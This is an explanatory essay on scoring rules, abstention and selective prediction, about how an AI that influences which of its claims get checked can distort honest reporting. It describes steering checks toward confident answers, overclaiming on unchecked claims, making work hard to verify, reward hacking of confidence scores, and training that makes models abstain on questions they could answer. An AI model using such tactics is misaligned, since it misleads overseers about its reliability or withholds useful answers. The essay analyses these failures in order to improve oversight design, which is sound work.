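# Incentive distortions when an AI chooses which of its claims get checked

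## Scoring rules and the assumption that every claim is checked

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecaster using the probability they stated for an event and whether the event happened. Meteorologists have graded weather forecasts this way since the mid-twentieth century, and AI developers now use scoring rules to train language models to state how confident they are in their answers. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. That guarantee depends on someone comparing every forecast with what happened. People can often check only part of what an AI system produces when it answers questions or writes code, and the AI's own behaviour affects which part. Its incentive to be honest can then weaken or reverse.

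A *claim* is a statement by the AI that is true or false, whether or not anyone finds out. The AI's *belief* p is the probability it actually assigns to the claim, and its *report* r is the probability it states. The *overseer* is the person, institution or system that rewards the AI and decides what to check. To *check* a claim is to find out whether it is true and let the result affect the AI's reward.

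### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Concern about forecasters gaming their scores long predates AI. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters at the U.S. Weather Bureau often found it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. This led to "hedging", or "playing the system". Brier wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

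The obvious scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster reports a probability r for an event, then earns r if it happens and 1 − r if it does not. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under constraints, points out that a forecaster with any belief above one half does best under this rule by claiming certainty.

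Brier's remedy was to square the error. In its reward form, the Brier score is

S(r,y) = 1 − (y − r)²

where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. (Brier wrote it as a penalty and added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the number.) A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects

p·[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)·[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the total otherwise. The expected score is therefore highest for an honest report, where it equals 1 − p(1 − p). If the forecaster's belief is 0.7, the expected score is 0.79 for an honest report, 0.75 for a report of 0.9 and 0.70 for a report of 1. This maximum is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.75, and rises to 1 as the forecaster approaches certainty, so the rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty.

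Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Many writers drop "strictly", but the distinction can matter. For example, a rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecaster reported as more likely happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 gets the same expected score, 0.7, for any report above 0.5, so exaggerating neither raises nor lowers it.

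The log score, the other well-known strictly proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme reports. If a claim turns out false, reports of 0.99 and 0.999 receive nearly the same Brier score (0.020 and 0.002), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A report of 1 on a false claim scores minus infinity, a penalty few overseers could impose.

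All these rules have a common construction, which the mathematician Leonard Savage described in 1971. Take any strictly convex curve G, one that bends upwards everywhere, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. To score a report r, draw the tangent to the curve at r and read off its height at the outcome y:

S(r,y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r).

Every strictly convex curve G yields a strictly proper rule for yes-or-no claims, and all such rules arise this way, apart from technicalities at the endpoints. The height G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p; for the Brier score it is 1 − p(1 − p). A forecaster who believes p but reports r has an expected score equal to the height at p of the tangent drawn at r. The curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so misreporting lowers the expected score by G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r), which is (p − r)² for the Brier score.

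Small lies incur very small penalties because the expected penalty is the square of the distance between the agent's report and its actual belief. If an agent's belief is 0.70, reporting 0.75 lowers its expected score by 0.0025, while reporting 1 lowers it by 0.09. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) apply Savage's construction to the oversight of AI agents and treat this loss as the penalty for pretending to know more than one does. An agent gains from pretending whenever the outside benefit exceeds the penalty, so even a small benefit can make a slight exaggeration worthwhile.

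The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score. If the forecaster's belief is 0.7, an honest report earns either 0.91 or 0.51, while a report of 0.5 always earns 0.75. A sufficiently risk-averse forecaster will report 0.5, even though the honest report earns 0.79 on average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) fixes this by applying Savage's construction to the value the agent places on each payment rather than to the payment itself. This works only if the overseer knows how risk-averse the agent is.

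### The premise behind the guarantee

Brier illustrated the score with a table of ten rain forecasts and the outcome of each. What a forecaster wrote had no effect on whether the grader saw the outcome. The proof above likewise averages over y as though the overseer always learns y, whatever r is. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* acknowledges that its account of paying experts for the truth "crucially relied on" access to the outcome. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, call the premise exogenous verification, meaning that the overseer sets the chance of a check without regard to the report. They show that without this premise, a proper score is no longer enough to make honesty the best policy.

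Without the premise, the AI's expected reward for a claim is

q(r)·E[S(r,Y)] + (1 − q(r))·d(r).

Here Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the AI assigns probability p to Y = 1 before anyone checks. E[S(r,Y)] is therefore the expected score worked out above, which is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)² for the Brier score. The *check probability* q(r) is the probability that the overseer checks the claim, which may depend on the report r. If nobody checks, which happens with probability 1 − q(r), the AI receives the *default payment* d(r), which may also depend on the report.

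The default score d, which the AI receives for an unchecked claim, determines whether it benefits from a check. This default is easy to overlook because setting it to zero looks like having no policy on unchecked claims. Suppose d is 0.9 for every claim. An honest AI with a belief of 0.7 expects to score 0.79 if the claim is checked, so it has an incentive to avoid the check. With a belief of 0.95, it expects to score 0.9525, so it has an incentive to seek one. If d is zero, it expects to benefit from every check.

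A default that rises with the report distorts reporting more. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) uses an expected reward of the same form to study a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest a few of them in class. In some of its schemes, a student whom the teacher does not retest keeps the grade she reported. For Brier-scored claims, the equivalent default is d(r) = r. With a one-in-ten chance of a check and a belief of 0.7, an honest report is worth 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.709, while a report of 1 is worth 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97. Meir and colleagues counter this incentive to exaggerate by penalizing students whose retest contradicts their report.

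Honesty remains the best policy however rarely claims are checked, as long as q and d are both constant. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates this with ten scientific studies, of which someone might replicate only one.

The formula assumes that, among claims with the same report, true ones are as likely to be checked as false ones. Lehmann gives an example where this assumption fails. A manager asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for the answer at the end of the quarter. Because a bankrupt firm can't pay, the respondent collects a score only if the firm survives. If the respondent believes the probability of bankruptcy is p and reports r, the expected payment under the Brier score is (1 − p)(1 − r²), so reporting zero is best whatever the value of p.

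Influencing which claims get checked is also different from influencing whether they are true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a forecast of inflation can push prices up by leading people to buy goods early. The paper shows that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation of the world in such cases. By contrast, what an AI says about whether a program has a bug or a patient had a fever last night does not change the answer.

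An AI can affect which of its claims get checked in several ways. It can decline to answer, which leaves no claim to check. If it has a say in the topic, it can choose questions on which it expects to do well. It can make a report that escapes review, for instance by rating a risk as minor when the overseer investigates only serious ones. It can show only favorable evidence, such as the test runs that succeeded. It can also make its work hard to check, for instance by writing a program so tangled that the overseer gives up before reaching a verdict. Several of these methods involve no false statement, so the penalty for misreporting does not apply to them.

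### What "incentive" means for a trained model

A human forecaster can be paid in money, but a language model's reward is a number used in training. In reinforcement learning, some procedure assigns a reward to each of the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the standard objective as maximising average reward over the training questions, which fits the assumption that the forecaster cares only about averages. An AI therefore has an incentive to do something if doing it earns more reward on average than the alternatives, so that training tends to make it more common. The model need not know the scoring rule or reason about it. However, training optimises imperfectly and cannot reinforce a trick that the model never tries.

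*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a case in which the connection to scoring rules is exact. A model draws one answer at random from its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that answer. On average, this adjusts the model in the same direction as training directly on its Brier score, but by half as much. Honest probabilities emerge from many small corrections, without the model considering whether to be honest. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with nothing subtracted, only accuracy counts, and *Narrow Decision Models* predicts an overconfident model.

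Deliberate reasoning can also lead a model to raise its stated confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found that language models did this when the instructions made selection for further use depend on stated confidence, even though the models had not been trained on that reward.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting how the reward is measured instead of doing what it was meant to encourage. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model must give an answer and a confidence, and its reward is the Brier score of the confidence alone. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report a confidence of zero, and receive the maximum reward of 1. Adding a point for a correct answer, as in a training method that *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes, removes that incentive. An answer with probability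 p of being correct, reported with confidence p, then earns 1 + p² on average, while the wrong answer still earns 1. The design of the bonus matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines schemes in which the bonus for correctness can vary with the stated confidence, and demonstrates reward hacking of the confidence scores on practical datasets.

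In training, every output gets a score, including those nobody has checked, so unchecked outputs always have a default score, whether or not the developer thought about it. This suggests an answer to a question Chan leaves open, which is how to penalize an algorithm for a failed audit. The developer can give the output a lower score. After training ends, this works only if the results of later checks are used in further training.

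### A hundred questions and ten checks

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods a weaker overseer uses to supervise an AI whose work it could not fully evaluate unaided. Evaluation is difficult, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), because an AI agent may act faster than a person can review, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Researchers have proposed methods such as debates between AI systems in front of a weaker judge and supervision of individual reasoning steps, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

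To compare the incentives, suppose an AI faces 100 questions and its overseer has time to check only ten answers. The AI gives its best answer a probability of 0.95 on 40 questions, 0.7 on another 40 and 0.5 on the remaining 20. These probabilities are accurate, in that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right, and likewise for the others.

| Belief in best answer | Questions | Expected right answers | Expected Brier score if honest | Cost of reporting 1 |
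|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 0.9525 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the overseer could check every answer, an honest AI's expected total would be 84.7 points, or 0.847 per question. Claiming certainty on every answer would lower the expected total to 76. If the overseer instead checks ten answers at random and gives no points for the rest, both totals fall to a tenth, 8.47 and 7.6, and honesty still scores higher.

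If the AI can steer all ten checks towards answers it believes at 0.95, its expected total rises to 9.525 without any false reports. Steering gains it about 1.06 points, more than the 0.87-point difference between honesty and blanket overconfidence under random checks. An overseer who looked only at the average score on checked answers would see 0.95 instead of the 0.85 that the whole set would have given, and might conclude that the AI was a better forecaster than it is. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and here the AI has chosen the set. The AI could also report certainty on all 60 questions where its belief is 0.7 or lower without losing any points, because none of those answers would be checked.

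## Abstention: when saying "I don't know" pays

The simplest way for an AI to avoid a check is to make no claim. *Abstention* means declining to answer a question, and *coverage* is the share of questions put to the AI that it answers. Even an overseer who checks every answer against a complete answer key learns nothing about what the AI believes on the questions it declined. The reward for declining therefore determines which of the AI's beliefs the overseer can check.

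### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the overseer picks t between 0 and 1. If the AI gives its best answer a probability p of being correct, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 puts it at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9. C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and researchers still call t Chow's threshold.

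The overseer can get the same behaviour without penalties by paying 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Each payment is the earlier one multiplied by 1 − t, with t then added, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The payment t is then the default payment d for a question with nothing to check.

The AI with 100 questions has confidence 0.95 in its best answer on 40 of them, 0.7 on another 40 and 0.5 on the last 20. This time the overseer can check every answer. At t = 0.75, each answer held at 0.95 gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, each at 0.7 loses 0.2, and each at 0.5 loses 1. The AI therefore does best by answering the 40 questions it is most confident about and declining the other 60. Its coverage is then 40%, and its *selective accuracy*, the share of correct answers among those it gives, is 95%. The table gives its expected total under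 three policies.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer all 100 | Answer the 80 believed at 0.7 or more | Answer the 40 believed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76 | 66 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 52 | 52 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −140 | −60 | 20 |

An AI that always abstained would score 0 in every row, so a negative score means that the AI would have done better by always abstaining.

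### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use the scoring rule in the top row of the table. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that language models still produce plausible falsehoods with confidence because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They imagine two similar models, one that signals when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who optimise for those scores favour it. They add that students bluff on written exams for the same reason but learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be useful, whereas language models are always being tested.

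In the later published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one answer has some chance of being correct and therefore an expected score above 0.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

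Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its instructions score replies out of 10, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one that may contain factual errors, so even there a guess may score higher than "I don't know".

In their case study, the researchers examine whether a developer would want to adopt a fix for hallucination. With the fix, a model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The researchers tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four frontier models of late 2025. The fix reduced wrong answers in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to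 a one-point penalty and the researchers scored by that rule, the fix raised all four scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok 4.

Changing the grading would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues prove that learning to predict text is enough to produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, even when the training data has no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Grading affects whether later training removes those errors or preserves them.

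### An opt-out from a proper score

Under threshold scoring, the AI either gives an answer or abstains. An overseer who also wants probabilities can keep a proper scoring rule and let the AI take a fixed reward d instead of being scored. An AI that honestly reports its belief p has an expected Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p), so it accepts scoring only when p(1 − p) is less than 1 − d. If d is 0.84, it accepts scoring when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8 and takes the fixed reward otherwise.

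The AI still reports honestly when it doesn't abstain. It chooses between the reward for abstaining and the Brier score before it states a probability, and the reward for abstaining doesn't depend on what it would have stated. Once it chooses to be scored, the Brier score alone determines its reward, so it does best by reporting the probability it believes.

The overseer still sees a selected sample. In the running example, the AI reports on the 40 questions where its belief is 0.95 and takes 0.84 points each for abstaining on the other 60, for an expected total of 40 × 0.9525 + 60 × 0.84 = 88.5 points. Without the opt-out, it would have expected 84.7. The average Brier score on its reports is 0.95, but it would have been 0.85 over all 100 questions. An overseer who uses the higher figure to measure what the AI knows will overestimate it, even though the AI has not misstated anything.

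Adding a constant to a proper scoring rule doesn't change what an AI should report, but it can change whether the AI abstains if the score for abstaining stays fixed. Suppose abstaining scores 0. Under the reward form of the Brier score, 1 − (y − r)², where y is the outcome (0 or 1) and r is the reported probability, the AI never gains by abstaining, because it expects at least 0.75 from an honest report. Under the penalty form, −(y − r)², it does better to abstain whenever it has any uncertainty. If an overseer switches from the reward form to the penalty form and leaves the abstention score at 0, the AI will go from answering every question to answering almost none.

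A fixed reward for opting out of the Brier score also leads the AI to abstain when its probability is near the middle of the range and answer when it is near either end. That makes sense for yes-or-no claims, where a 0.1 probability that a program has a bug is as informative as a 0.9 probability. It makes less sense for the AI's best answer to an open question, since an answer with a 0.1 chance of being right is rarely useful. Adding a point for a correct answer solves this. The expected reward for an honest report becomes 1 + p², which always rises with p, so an opt-out worth 1 + t² restores a single threshold, with the AI abstaining below t and answering above it. For a threshold of 0.75, the opt-out must be worth 1.5625.

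Threshold scoring and the Brier score are closely related. Suppose the AI reports confidence r in its answer, and the overseer then draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If r exceeds t, the overseer treats the report as an answer, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Otherwise the overseer treats it as an abstention, worth t. Averaged over all values of t, the AI earns r + (1 − r²)/2 if the answer is right and (1 − r²)/2 if it is wrong. In both cases, this is half the sum of the Brier score (1 minus the squared error) and a point for correctness. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores. A single threshold tests the AI's confidence at only one point, so at t = 0.75 an AI that answers is scored the same way whether its confidence is 0.76 or 0.99.

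Selection of this kind is separate from false reporting, which begins when the reward for an unchecked claim depends on what the AI reported. A student who keeps her self-reported grade unless the teacher retests her has a reason to inflate it. A fixed grade for opting out would not give her that reason. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in between, training with the Brier score but giving every report below the answering threshold the same constant score. This left the rule proper but not strictly proper. Changing a report within the range below the threshold did not change its score, so training did not correct it, and the stated confidence drifted to the threshold.

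### Stating the cost of an error

Setting a threshold requires knowing how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Often nobody knows this, or the answer depends on the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any t strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with that ranking.

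They reply that the overseer can state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". A benchmark can then include the same question at several thresholds and reward a model for adjusting. The designer no longer has to find the one correct penalty for errors, because the test measures whether the model follows whatever penalty it is given. They acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. This kind of test doesn't measure how well a model judges how much an error would matter in an ordinary conversation.

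The reply also depends on models responding to a stated rule, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the case study, all four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. Without the consistency check, though, all four scored below zero at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, so they would have done better by declining every question. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found even less response. They told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points on tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right nine times in ten and never abstains averages −9.1 points per question. The two studies used different questions, and ignorance may be easier to notice on SimpleQA's obscure facts than on an exam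 problem with a plausible line of reasoning.

Moon tested whether a model abstains more often because it is comparing its confidence with the threshold or because it is reacting to wording that mentions abstention. The experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four fully open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them short factual questions with a stated threshold, and in some prompts added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

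At t = 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had little effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Some checkpoints also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which a model with fixed beliefs following Chow's rule would never do. In the worst checkpoint, this happened on 40% of the questions.

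Under the plain rule at t = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, with averages between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question. This was partly due to poor decisions about when to abstain, but the checkpoints were also right on only 35% to 61% of questions when forced to answer. Moon therefore also showed models their own answers, told them how likely each answer was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

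With the "I abstain" line, the average score at t = 0.75 was slightly above that of always abstaining, because the models answered only 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right. This policy is safe but wastes knowledge. At t = 0.5, the models answered 7% of questions under the same line. Moon compared this with a threshold applied outside the model, using the probability the model gave to its answer being true, corrected with graded examples. With the outside threshold, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy and earned a clearly higher score. But this method depended on having suitable examples. When the correction was made on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the score at t = 0.75 fell below that of always abstaining.

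These were small models, and some larger ones did better. Under the plain rule, one 32-billion-parameter model scored well above what it would have earned by always abstaining. But with the "I abstain" line, abstention did not rise by more than 4.8 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 in any of the eight additional models that Moon tested. An overseer who sees a model frequently abstain cannot infer that it is taking the stated penalty for an error into account.

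### Training with penalties

If stating the penalty has little effect, an alternative is to train the model with it. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Correct answers earned 1 point and abstentions 0, and they trained each version of the model with a different penalty for errors. Without a penalty, the model was wrong on about 15% of puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. On competition mathematics with a larger model, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised accuracy on answered questions from 88.6% to 95.8%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

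Other work rewards abstention directly. For example, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for stopping partway through its reasoning. The developer tunes this reward to control how often the model abstains.

Training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has proved harder than training a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and included it in the prompt, abstention rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. Moon trained a model to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 17% of questions at 0.3 but 31% at 0.5, although a stricter threshold should lead it to answer fewer. The abstention was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but more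 than 90% when the prompt also asked it to keep the reply to a few words.

Training with a large penalty can also make a model abstain too often. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling back to about 10%.

Che and colleagues explain how this collapse happens. During training, a model answers each question with some probability and abstains otherwise. It learns which is better only by trying both, so the learning signal shrinks as the probability of answering approaches zero. Suppose that answering everything would lose points on average, and that the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. The many questions that lose points then lower the shared tendency, and the model stops answering even questions it would get right.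 Developers commonly add a term to the reward that draws a model back towards its original behaviour, but the effect of this term shrinks by the same factor as the learning signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

In the running example, the risk depends on the threshold. At t = 0.75, answering everything earns 4 points total, so the condition for collapse is not met. At t = 0.9, answering everything loses 140 points, and an AI that could have earned 20 by answering selectively may end up with 0.

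Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 questions that the model had answered well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it still had the knowledge. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the harder questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, abstained for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, though that result comes from a single run.

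A detail of the training algorithm can also change the threshold. GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of responses to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average and, in its standard form, divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, the model is in effect training with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, whatever the developer intended. Che and colleagues show that with a nominal penalty of 4.5 and a threshold of 0.82, the model learns to answer questions it has only a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, even though answering them loses points on average under the intended rule.

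Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, add that a model's ability changes while it trains. If a correct answer earns reward r and an abstention earns reward b, training favours answering when the success rate times r exceeds b. A model that keeps answering improves and may reach that threshold, while a model that abstains gets no practice. On grade-school mathematics, they counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up answering at most 20% of problems. No run collapsed when answering earned a higher average reward than abstaining at the start of training, but they also found an abstention reward at which every run collapsed.

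These results don't rule out successful training with penalties. *TIAR* (2026) reports that teaching models of about 8 billion parameters to abstain on unanswerable questions narrowed their gap with much larger commercial systems. Che and colleagues note that *TIAR* uses a penalty of 1, at which the distortion from GRPO makes no difference, and that always answering may not be a losing policy on its training questions.

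They propose removing the option of abstaining during training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and its reward is the Brier score plus a bonus for correctness. The developer applies the abstention threshold only after training. The bonus must exceed one point. At exactly one point, the expected reward is 1 + p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is flat at p = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no immediate incentive to improve. With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to answering about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

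It is unclear whether relying on a model's confidence works better than penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with one trained to state its confidence in words, and the penalty-trained models scored higher whenever the scoring penalized errors. Che and colleagues used an added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test confidence stated in words. Penalties may make a model abstain when it knows the answer, while the other method may rely on a confidence figure that the model has not learned to state well.

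### Frontier models on tests that penalize errors

Scores on such tests have risen quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, which is scored from −100 to 100. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize abstentions, which implies a threshold of 0.5. In early results, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. During 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43.

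In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had a hallucination rate of 4%. A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by answering correctly or by declining to answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

High accuracy reduces the need to abstain, but less so when errors are penalized more heavily. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 79 right scores 16 at t = 0.75, where each error loses 3 points, so it does better than if it always abstained. At t = 0.9, where each error loses 9 points, the same answers score −110.

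## Selective prediction: accuracy on the questions answered

An overseer who cannot say how bad an error is cannot choose a single confidence threshold for answering, but can still measure a model's performance at every threshold. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the overseer compares its error rates at different thresholds. This helps the overseer decide which cases to leave to a machine. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, describes a system that keeps its most confident classifications of cervical cells and defers the rest. The same measure works badly as a reward, because an AI can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by answering very few.

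### The risk-coverage curve

A model's *selective risk* is its error rate on the questions it answers, or 1 minus its selective accuracy. The *risk-coverage curve* plots this risk against coverage as the cut-off moves. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) traces the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). An overseer can use the curve to find the highest coverage that keeps risk under a cap, or the lowest risk at a fixed coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to convert the first problem into the second.

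In the running example, the AI expects to get 76% right if it answers all 100 questions, 82.5% if it drops the 20 it is 50% confident in, and 95% if it answers only the 40 it is 95% confident in. The curve therefore stays at a risk of 5% up to 40% coverage, then climbs to 17.5% at 80% coverage and 24% at full coverage. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that a higher cut-off usually lowers the risk, but not always, because a model may be wrong about which of its answers are doubtful.

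Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. For n questions, this area is the average of the selective risks at coverages 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage. In the running example the area is about 0.114. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the risk would be 24% at every coverage and the area would be 0.24. If the AI knew exactly which 24 answers were wrong, it could keep the risk at zero up to 76% coverage, and the area would be about 0.033. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this best possible area to separate how well a model judges its answers from how many it gets right.

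The area itself would be a reasonable reward if the overseer could check everything. The AI would have to answer every question and rank its answers by confidence. An error on its top-ranked answer would count in all 100 averages and add 0.052 to the area, while an error on the last would add 0.0001, so the AI does best by ranking honestly. But the area depends only on the order of the answers, so this reward doesn't encourage the AI to report calibrated confidences. An AI that reported 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 where it believed 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 would get the same area as if it had reported what it believed.

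### Selective accuracy as a reward

Suppose the overseer rewards the AI only for its selective accuracy. If the AI has given k answers with average probability a of being right, another answer with probability p changes the average to (ka + p)/(k + 1), which is lower whenever p is below a. The AI should therefore answer only the question it is most likely to get right. In the running example, 40 questions tie for the highest probability, so it expects the same reward for answering one of them or all 40. If it were 99% sure of one question, it would answer only that one.

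A coverage requirement prevents this. If the AI must answer at least 80 questions, it picks the 80 it is surest of and expects to get 82.5% of them right. But the requirement is hard to choose without knowing how much the AI knows. Requiring 80 answers makes the AI answer 40 questions on which its belief is 0.7, which is a mistake if wrong answers are harmful enough to justify a threshold of 0.75.

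Capping the risk has a different flaw. Under a cap of 10%, the AI can answer the 40 questions on which it is 95% confident and another ten on which it is only 70% confident, because the more confident answers keep the average risk within the cap.

The overseer could also penalize unanswered questions by subtracting a constant times the share left unanswered. The table compares this score with selective accuracy alone and with a score that divides by all 100 questions.

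| Reward | Answer 1 | Answer 40 | Answer 80 | Answer 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.825 | 0.760 |
| Selective accuracy, price 0.30 | 0.653 | 0.770 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
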